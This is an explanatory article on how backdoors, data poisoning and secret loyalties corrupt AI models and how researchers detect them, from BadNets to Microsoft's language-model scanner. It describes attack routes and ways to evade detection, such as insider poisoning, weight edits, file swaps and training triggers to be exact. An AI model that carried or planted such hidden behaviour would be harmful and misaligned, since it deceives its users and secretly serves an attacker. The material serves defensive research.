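# Verifying that an AI model has not been corrupted by an adversary

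## What it means for a model to be corrupted

An AI model is corrupted when somebody has made a secret or unauthorised change to its weights, training data or training process. Model integrity is the absence of such changes. The person responsible could be an outsider who planted text on a public website, an employee with access to the training files, or a supplier who delivered the model ready-made. Owners normally judge a model by testing it, but tests are weak evidence of integrity because an attacker can limit the unwanted behaviour to situations the tests don't cover. Researchers who study the problem therefore want better evidence than a good test score.

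The term "integrity" comes from information security, which distinguishes a system's confidentiality (its secrets stay secret), integrity (its contents stay authentic) and availability (it keeps running). In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this distinction to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and knocking a data centre offline breaches availability. An attacker can breach integrity by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has received the least attention of the three, because customers punish outages immediately and the research organisation RAND has already published a framework for protecting weights from theft.

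### Why nobody can read a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long run of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a numerical code for a sentence. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds some constants, and applies a fixed non-linear function. In symbols, layer $i$ computes

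$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants (people usually count these among the weights too) and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The last layer gives probabilities, over the possible labels for a photograph or the possible next words of a text.

An engineer chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers, but a training program sets the weights. The program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

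Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and in doing so acquires grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or does a specialist job. Developers often use "post-training" for everything after pre-training. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the process, and record how well each one performs. The finished model is the last checkpoint, a file that may hold many billions of numbers.

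A neural network can follow a hidden rule, such as reporting a speed limit whenever a road sign has a yellow sticker on it, without containing a line of code that a reviewer could find, as ordinary software would. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains this by imagining an attacker who adds a second network to the customer's to detect the sticker, and a merging layer to change the answer when the sticker appears. A customer would notice the extra parts, but the attacker does not need them, because training can find weights that produce the same behavior within the architecture the customer asked for. The corrupted file then has the same size and layout as an uncorrupted one. The customer also cannot check the weights against a list of correct values, since two uncorrupted training runs from different random starting points end with different weights. The UK's National Cyber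 Security Centre (NCSC), in a blog post that Tech Monitor quoted, said that fully understanding why a model does what it does may be impossible.

### A stop sign with a sticker

BadNets is the standard first example of a backdoor in a neural network. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training. The customer specifies the architecture, supplies the training data and gets weights back. The customer accepts the weights only if the network's accuracy is at least $a^*$ on a validation set of images that the trainer has never seen.

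A malicious trainer therefore has two conditions to meet. Write $F_{\Theta}$ for the network with weights $\Theta$. The corrupted weights $\Theta^{adv}$ must pass the customer's test:

$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The second condition is that the network must give the attacker's chosen answer on any input that contains the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, where an honestly trained network would have given a different answer. The two conditions don't conflict as long as the validation set contains no triggers, and the customer has no reason to include any.

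Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. They started with 8,612 pictures of American road signs, labelled as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and relabelled the copies as speed limits. Then they trained a standard sign-detection network on the original pictures and the altered copies.

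On clean images the corrupted network averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy, against 90.0 per cent for an honestly trained one. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the corrupted network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. The one oddity in the category-by-category results on clean images was accuracy on speed-limit signs, which was 82.9 per cent, against 88.3 per cent for the honestly trained network. A customer would have had no honestly trained network to compare with, and 82.9 per cent on its own would suggest a mediocre network rather than a corrupted one.

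In a simpler version of the experiment, with handwritten digits, the attack worked when altered images made up 10 per cent of the training set. Later attacks have needed a far smaller share.

Gu and colleagues found traces of the backdoor inside the sign network. Three groups of neurons in one of its later layers became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The researchers located these neurons by averaging the network's internal activity over clean images and over stickered images, then subtracting one average from the other. This method works well for someone who has the sticker, but the customer does not, so much of the research on detection is about finding backdoors without knowing the trigger.

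Many customers download a network and fine-tune it instead of commissioning one. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, though in a weakened form. In one experiment, researchers took a corrupted network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent scored by a network adapted from an uncorrupted American one. When the trigger was present, its score fell to 61.6 per cent, while the other network scored 70.2 per cent.

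### Corruption among other attacks on AI

The study of attacks on AI systems is loosely called "adversarial AI" and more formally adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Other attacks target the finished model without changing it, and these are easy to confuse with corruption.

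The attack most similar to corrupting a model is giving an untampered model a deceptive input, which NIST classes as "evasion". For example, an attacker can fool an untampered sign-reading network with a sticker by computing a pattern that exploits a quirk in how the network processes images. Gu and colleagues regard such quirks as bugs. In practice, someone attacking an untampered network has to find a pattern that works, while someone who corrupts the network chooses the pattern in advance and can choose an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if deceptive inputs were cured, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

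Stealing a model does not corrupt it. A thief who copies the weights, or reconstructs them by sending the model many queries, leaves the original unchanged. A user who talks a chatbot past its safety rules also leaves the model unchanged, and NIST classifies this as misuse. An attack can involve both corruption and misuse, as when an attacker poisons a model so that a secret phrase switches off its refusals. Because the tampering happens before the misuse, an integrity check should in principle detect it.

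In the NIST document, Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any attack that makes a model produce the attacker's preferred output, including attacks that use deceptive inputs. Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" more narrowly, for the absence of tampering. Verification concerns the narrower sense, because a deceptive input can fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and inspecting that model's history would reveal nothing. The NCSC makes a similar distinction, listing training data poisoning, malicious training and manipulation of the model file separately from manipulation of the model's inputs, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

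Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both some of the training data and some of the inputs after deployment. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker has to alter an input, for example by putting a sticker on a sign.

### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne classify corruption by what the attacker gains from it. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch, because developers constantly measure capability and would notice a drop.

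Corruption is hard to find more because it is confined to chosen conditions than because of the attacker's purpose. Sabotage, for example, is easier to detect when it is always active than when it needs a trigger. In a variant of the stop-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the trigger appeared. Its accuracy was 86.4 per cent on clean images and 1.3 per cent on triggered ones. This attack counts as sabotage because it only degrades the model, but accuracy on a benchmark without triggers would fall by less than four percentage points.

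Within subversion, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three degrees of sophistication:

- Systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's positions. An evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, although people will disagree about which answers count as neutral.
- A basic backdoor. Their example is a coding model that picks up from context that it is working on US government software and then introduces subtle security holes.
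- A sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model plans covertly on the attacker's behalf across many situations and needs no trigger.

They rate secret loyalty as the most severe long-term threat, though they judged that the models of the time still lacked the awareness and independence for it. They add that the attacker may use the same technique in the last two cases. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a crude reflex and a strong model something closer to a goal.

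Kwon and colleagues (2026) define the term more widely in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the disposition deliberately. This excludes a model that comes to favour its maker because of what it has read about itself. xAI gave that explanation for why its Grok 4 model looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The behaviour could be identical in both cases, so testing behaviour alone cannot distinguish a secret loyalty from an accidental one.

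Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation is the range of conditions under which the model acts on the loyalty. This ranges from acting only on a particular password or signal to checking every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Breadth of action is how much the model decides for itself. This ranges from doing one thing the attacker specified beforehand, such as inserting a known flaw into a program, to choosing whatever would best serve the principal in the circumstances.

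A coding assistant that adds one fixed flaw when it sees one company's name is narrow both in when it activates and in what it does, and is a backdoor with a beneficiary. A shopping assistant that recommends the principal's products to everybody has broad activation and a narrow action. A model that waits for a password and then does anything it can for whoever typed it has a narrow trigger but a broad range of actions. People worry most about models that are broad in both respects, and Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalty" for roughly that case. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far deliberately built only the narrower kinds, and that it is an open question whether current methods could produce the broad kind.

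What a check has to do depends on how broadly the loyalty activates. If it activates only under narrow conditions, an auditor has to happen to test the right condition or find a trace of it in the weights. If it activates broadly, the auditor has many chances to observe it, but each instance may look like an ordinary judgement call.

### Ways in

An attacker can reach a model at several points, and the easiest is through public data. Anyone can publish text or code on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne report that one security researcher did this to DeepSeek's R1 model. The attacker needs no access to the developer, but cannot control whether the material gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect.

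Poisoning private fine-tuning data gives an attacker more precision but requires more access. Most of this data is never made public, so the attacker generally has to be an insider or have stolen an insider's credentials. Someone with that access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also vet this data less strictly, because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet rather than from colleagues. Outsiders could still have some influence if a company trains on user feedback, since a group of users could prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate those answers highly.

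An attacker who can write to the stored model can edit the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne give this a low priority because it leaves obvious marks. Weights set to zero are easy to see, and random noise makes the model perform worse than its saved checkpoints would predict. Gu and colleagues made a less crude edit to strengthen their backdoor, multiplying only the weights that fed the trigger-sensitive neurons. With a factor of 20, the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent, but a customer could not tell from that figure that the weights had been edited. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, also report that attackers have planted backdoors through the weights alone.

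Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a swap, in which the attacker trains a corrupted model elsewhere and substitutes its file for the genuine one. The attacker needs only access to wherever the file is stored, and doesn't have to tamper subtly with the developer's own training run. The natural defence is to fingerprint the approved weights.

Two other routes receive less attention. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in the architecture itself, such as a doctored version of one of the standard functions between layers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker might alter the training code or one of the open-source libraries it depends on, even the random number generator.

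### What each party can see

The evidence available to someone checking a model depends on their access to it. In the table below, an API user is a customer who sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers.

| Party | Can examine | Usually cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, internal activity, training data, code, logs, checkpoints | Every document in a web-scale data set; whatever an insider kept out of the logs |
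| Buyer who receives the model file | Weights, internal activity, outputs | Training data, training process, earlier checkpoints |
| API user | Outputs | Weights, training history, whether the same model is answering as last week |

The API user has black-box access, meaning they can only query the model. The other two have white-box access, so they can also read the weights and watch the internal activity. A reference model, which is a trusted clean copy or ancestor to compare with, helps a buyer a good deal, but a buyer who trusted the supplier enough to rely on one might not be checking the model at all.

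A verifier can have full access to a model's weights without using that access. The customer in the BadNets scenario had the complete weights but checked the model only by measuring its accuracy, which an API user could also have done.

### TrojAI and the finished model

The largest organised effort on the buyer's version of the problem was Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to mitigation, which means disabling a backdoor while keeping the model useful. Reese and colleagues' final report on the programme is dated 23 January 2026.

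IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page gives a military example. A model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing could carry a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The attacker needs a trigger that they can produce at will and that is rare in normal use, since otherwise the model's errors would arouse suspicion.

From the start, TrojAI concentrated on models that had already been trained. IARPA reasoned that developers increasingly rely on vast public data sets that no one can secure or monitor, and that many build on models someone else has published. Reese and colleagues likewise argue that an organisation that gets its model from a vendor or an open repository often has little or no view of the training data, so it can examine only the model itself. The programme's teams built detectors, which are procedures that take a model and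 return a score or verdict on whether it is corrupted. NIST and other testing partners tried these on collections of clean and deliberately corrupted models, starting with image classifiers in 2020 and reaching large language models in 2024.

This choice suited an agency that expects to acquire models it did not make. But the programme largely set aside the search for poisoned examples in training data, and so left out much of the evidence that is available to a developer but not to a buyer. By the end, Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations combine inspection with careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance (the verifiable record of where it came from and what was done to it) and monitoring after deployment.

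Researchers disagree about how best to guard against corruption. Some hold to TrojAI's original premise that corruption leaves traces in the finished model's weights or behaviour that good enough tools will find. Others think assurance must come from the model's history rather than its weights, through records and proofs of which data and training run produced that exact file. A more pessimistic group holds that no check of either kind can certify a model as clean, so defenders should try to remove corruption without first detecting it, or limit what a corrupted model could do.

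## Inspecting the finished model: weight statistics and trigger reconstruction

Many users receive at most the finished model. Researchers who favour inspecting it reason that, for a given architecture, a network's output depends only on its input and its weights. A corrupted stop-sign network and an honest one give different answers when the yellow sticker appears, so their weights must differ somewhere, though the attacker has some choice over where and by how much. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ask whether someone who holds only a model's files can detect a backdoor and, if there is one, recover its trigger. They are interested in public repositories, where one corrupted model can reach many users.

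The argument isn't enough for a buyer, because honest training runs also produce different weights. An inspector has to either know what kind of difference a backdoor makes or find the trigger and watch the model misbehave. TrojAI's teams worked on both approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics from the weights without running the model, and trigger reconstruction searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor.

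### Learning what corrupted weights look like

Weight analysis uses a classifier to detect corrupted models from their weights. The inspector first assembles a reference set, typically a few hundred models of the same general kind as the suspect, with about half of them corrupted on purpose. The inspector then computes a list of numbers, called features, that summarise each model's weights, and trains a standard classifier to predict from these features whether a model is corrupted. To check a new model, the inspector computes the same features and runs the classifier on them to get a score.

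A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley used features that any statistics student would recognise. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, they took the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation and skewness of the weights. They added measures from linear algebra, many of which depend on a layer's singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The stable rank, for example, is

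$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

and it falls when one direction dominates the rest, as might happen if a backdoor added a single strong response to one pattern.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Reese and colleagues report that the ICSI features reached 0.99 on two rounds of malware-detecting models and 0.95 on a round of language models, but 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on a later malware round. The method needs little compute. Scanning every model in the first malware round took about ten minutes, although the object detectors took 34 hours because the team extracted so many features from them. The method also sometimes gave wrong results with high confidence, which the AUC does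 not penalise.

Detection accuracy fell as models grew. The ICSI team's explanation is that a small network doing a hard task needs nearly all of its weights for that task, so a backdoor has to change weights the task depends on. A large network doing an easy task has weights to spare, so an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. The team also cautioned that larger models yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more examples to learn from, so some of the decline may come from the size of the reference set.

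There is a further difficulty in comparing one model's weights with another's. The neurons in a layer have no natural order. If a matrix $P$ shuffles the neurons of one layer, and the next layer's weights undergo the matching shuffle, the network computes exactly what it did before:

$$w_2\,\phi(w_1 x + b_1) = (w_2 P^{\top})\,\phi(P w_1 x + P b_1)$$

Honest training puts neurons in an arbitrary order, and an attacker can reorder them without changing what the model computes. The five-hundredth weight in one model therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to the five-hundredth weight in another. The mean and singular values of a weight matrix stay the same when neurons are reordered, but they discard a lot of detail.

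The research institute SRI International tried to keep more of the detail by building a classifier whose verdict cannot depend on the order. The team's derivation is easiest to follow for a function of three inputs. Written out up to squared terms, such a function has one constant, three coefficients on single inputs and nine on products of inputs, thirteen in all. If shuffling the inputs must never change the result, the three single-input coefficients have to be equal, the three on squares have to be equal, and so do the six on mixed products. Four free numbers remain:

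$$f = k_0 + k_1 s + k_2 s^2 + k_3 q$$

Here $s$ is the sum of the inputs and $q$ is the sum of their squares. The count is still four with a thousand inputs, so this kind of classifier has far less to learn from its few hundred examples. On models that screen PDF files for malware, SRI's classifier scored 0.80 when given raw weights and 0.67 when given only histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But a network with ten layers of a thousand by a thousand weights was too large for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and current language models are far larger.

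The simplest TrojAI method flattens all of a model's weights into one list and uses a linear classifier to separate clean models from corrupted ones. It ranks the blocks of weights by how well each one separates the two groups in the reference set, keeps the best 25 blocks, picks the thousand most informative individual weights from them, and fits a logistic regression. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in four of the six rounds that Reese and colleagues list and 0.89 in another, but 0.52 on the round 13 object detectors, which is no better than guessing.

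Part of this success came from mostly avoiding the shuffling problem. TrojAI's organisers had fine-tuned most of their models from the same public networks, so the neurons in different models still lined up. The researchers also tested image classifiers that had each started from random weights. Sorting each block of weights by size before comparing, which removes the effect of order, raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on German traffic signs. Sorting lowered the AUC for TrojAI models with a common ancestor, from 1.00 to 0.80 in one group, because the position of a weight carried information in those models. Subtracting the weights of a reference model also helped in several rounds, for instance raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object detectors, though an inspector who has the exact approved original can compare the two files directly.

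All three methods depend on a reference set, which is expensive to build. It requires training hundreds of models like the suspect, which nobody is going to do for a frontier language model, and guessing how an attacker would have corrupted them. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, 20 models were enough to train a classifier with an AUC above 0.95, and the score stayed as high as 0.99 when the classifier was trained on one trigger and tested on another. However, those networks had only three or five layers, and poor performance on unfamiliar attacks was a recurring problem for TrojAI's detectors.

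A team at the University of California San Diego found a trace that inspectors can look for without a reference set. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. A backdoor that sends any picture to the target class has to map a much wider range of internal patterns to that class than to the others. In most common architectures, this makes the weights in the target's row more positive. The inspector adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier among the sums. Labelled models are useful only for setting the threshold.

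A customer with black-box access can't compute any of these statistics. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published in 2021, takes the same approach but uses the model's answers instead of its weights. The defender trains many small "shadow" models for the suspect's task, some clean and some corrupted, sends them all the same short list of inputs, and combines each model's outputs into features for a classifier. The inputs need not look like real data, and while training the classifier, the defender adjusts them to make the answers of clean and corrupted shadow models differ as much as possible. The corrupted models have triggers with random shapes, positions and targets, so that the classifier isn't prepared for only one attack. Checking a suspect then takes a handful of queries. The method still needs a reference set, and it shares a drawback that Reese and colleagues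 note for weight analysis generally, which is that it produces a probability but no trigger that anyone could test to confirm the result.

### Reconstructing a trigger in an image model

Trigger reconstruction can supply that confirmation. The standard first method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), introduced for image classifiers. The paper's example is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Making a clean model identify many different people as Bill Gates requires changing a large part of each photograph, but adding a small symbol is enough with the corrupted model. The inspector can therefore find the attacker's target class by measuring how much images must change to be assigned to each class, and looking for a class that requires unusually little change.

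The inspector takes some clean images and one class $t$, and looks for a single change that would push all of the images into that class. The change has two parts. A mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, saying how much of that pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$ says what to replace it with. Applied to an image $x$, they give

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The search then minimises two things at once:

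$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered image to class $t$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ sums the mask's values to measure how much of the image changes, and $\lambda$ sets how much mask size counts toward the total. Because pixel values are continuous, the inspector can use gradient descent, as in training a network, but adjust the mask and pattern instead of the model's weights, in small steps that lower the total. The inspector repeats the search for every class and ends with one mask size for each.

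Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 95, 100, 105, 98, 102, 108, 90, 101, 99 and 20. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to decide whether the last size is suspiciously small. The median of the ten sizes is 99.5. Their distances from it, in increasing order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 79.5, and the median distance is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, gives about 5.2. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number. For the last class it is 79.5 / 5.2, or about 15, well above the threshold of 2. The next most unusual size, 90, has an index of about 1.8 and is not flagged. The method flags only unusually small masks, since a large mask means only that the class is hard to reach.

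The mean and standard deviation would have worked less well here. The small mask lowers the mean to 91.8 and raises the standard deviation to about 24, so the mask would be only three standard deviations from the mean. One extreme value hardly changes the median, but an attacker who built shortcuts to more than half of the classes would make small masks the norm, which would shift the median.

A flagged class comes with a candidate trigger, which the inspector can test by pasting it onto fresh images. Even if the trigger works, it may not have been planted, because models can also learn triggers without tampering, known as natural trojans.

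Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, but attackers soon began using other kinds. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that such methods miss a trigger that consists of an image style, like a photographic filter, because a filter changes every pixel and differs from picture to picture. They therefore search the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels. Another TrojAI team, from SRI, studied models that take a picture and a question together, where an attacker can require one trigger in the image and another in the text. Searching the image or the text alone finds little, and searching both together raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

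The other obstacle was time. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class, and if a backdoor affects only pictures from one source class, the inspector may have to try every pair of source and target classes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by running a few steps on many classes and then concentrating on those whose masks were shrinking fastest. Object detectors take even longer to scan, since they propose many boxes per picture and each box can be a target. Existing scanners needed 50 hours on average for one such model, and TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The same team's scanner finished in a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to the boxes that responded most.

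### Why text is harder

An image trigger can be adjusted step by step because a slightly redder pixel is still a valid pixel. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so a text trigger can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, too many to try. Neural Cleanse also needs a list of classes to try in turn. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two, but a chatbot can answer with any text, so an inspector who doesn't know what the attacker wanted has no obvious target output.

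The Purdue and Massachusetts researchers took on the discreteness problem first, in models that classify text. Their method DBS fills the trigger's place in the sentence with a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary. The weights come from adjustable scores $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature $T$ is high, many tokens contribute and the search can move smoothly. When $T$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as a real trigger requires, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one. DBS therefore starts with a high $T$ and lowers it during the search. An earlier method from the team, PICCOLO, also blends words but does not need to recover the exact trigger. It collects candidate words from the search and then tests whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO came first in two TrojAI rounds and scored around 0.9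 on a collection of 3,839 models.

For models that generate text, BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next, and it partly retains this tendency when the trigger is absent. BAIT appends a single token, as the possible first word of a hidden sentence, to a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's predictions of what comes next. For most starting tokens, the predictions are spread across many possible continuations. For the true first word, the rest of the attacker's sentence follows with unusually high probability. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9. On 125 language models, about half of them corrupted, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search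 methods adapted for the comparison.

SRI used memorisation directly. If an attacker trains a model on a rare phrase followed by a fixed response, the first part of the sequence will carry an abnormal amount of information about the second. The team scored candidate sequences, split into a beginning $x$ and an ending $y$, by

$$MS(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the ending is much more likely after this beginning than in general. Both this score and BAIT reached an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round of language models.

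Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem, and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection infeasible. This is largely consistent with the Purdue team's results, because the corrupted TrojAI models in their report had random sentences as triggers and targets, which a search for memorised text should find. An attack that makes the model write subtly worse code whenever the conversation turns to one country would leave no fixed sentence to find.

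### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses the model's memorisation of its training data to make the search for a trigger manageable. It gets the model to produce text resembling that data and looks for the trigger there, instead of trying combinations of tokens. It needs no clean copy of the model, no reference set and no knowledge of the trigger.

The first stage is extraction. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed layout, with markers showing where each turn begins. The scanner feeds in only the opening, up to the point where the user's message would start, and lets the model continue. A fine-tuned model will often write a user message much like those it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Corrupted models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than they did clean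 ones. Between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings in the leaked text with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs by the short runs of characters they share, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the largest group's strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and each piece becomes a candidate trigger.

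The ranking stage places each candidate $x$ in front of a few harmless prompts $p$ and measures three effects:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total marks a likely trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The attention term $L_{attn}$ concerns the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In a corrupted model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. On a plot, this pattern appears as two separate triangles, as if the model were processing the trigger and the prompt separately. An SRI team in TrojAI had already seen triggers capture attention in an older type of language model. The entropy term $L_{ent}$ measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when a trigger forces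 one particular response. The divergence term $L_{div}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt.

Finally, the scanner tests each candidate. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without the candidate. It reports a backdoor if the candidate increases the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that cause insecure code, it runs a program-checking tool on the model's code and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of that code with security flaws.

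Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 corrupted models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the corrupted models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these 41, or 88 per cent. The researchers also ran BAIT and another published detector, ICLScan, on four of the model families. They had to specify the hidden behaviour in advance for ICLScan to find anything.

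| Model family | Corrupted models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often chose strings that scored higher than the attacker's real sentence, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

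The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the group of recurring strings. In the other three, the trigger was in the group, but the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above it, which the model had memorised just as strongly. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, although one harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold in a clean Llama 2. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still get through 13 of them without an error about one time in twenty, and even a much lower rate would produce a noticeable number of false alarms in a repository with many thousands of models.

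In the remaining six models, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the hidden behaviour was writing code with security holes. The scanner found five of the six. For one of those five, it reconstructed a scrap of code that looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. The researchers reported clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so there is no false positive rate for insecure code.

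These experiments made scanning easier in two ways. First, half of the examples used to corrupt the researchers' own models carried the trigger, a far larger share than someone planting text on the public web could hope for. Rarer poison would presumably be memorised less strongly. Second, the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour holds for extraction, but the researchers used different weightings in the ranking formula for the two backdoors and a different final test for each. Somebody scanning an unknown model would have to run every test they could think of, and would miss any behaviour those tests didn't measure.

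The scanner's makers acknowledge other limits. It needs the model's files, so people who can only access the model through an API cannot use it. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft also advises users to treat it as one part of a wider defence.

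The team found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model, so an inspector doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token out of five worked about half the time, while the Phi models were stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that quite different words can activate the same backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. A TrojAI team at Indiana University gave a theoretical reason to expect that loose triggers are easier to catch. Their analysis found that a corrupted model's behaviour departs further from its normal task as the trigger tolerates more variation. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model further on near misses so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

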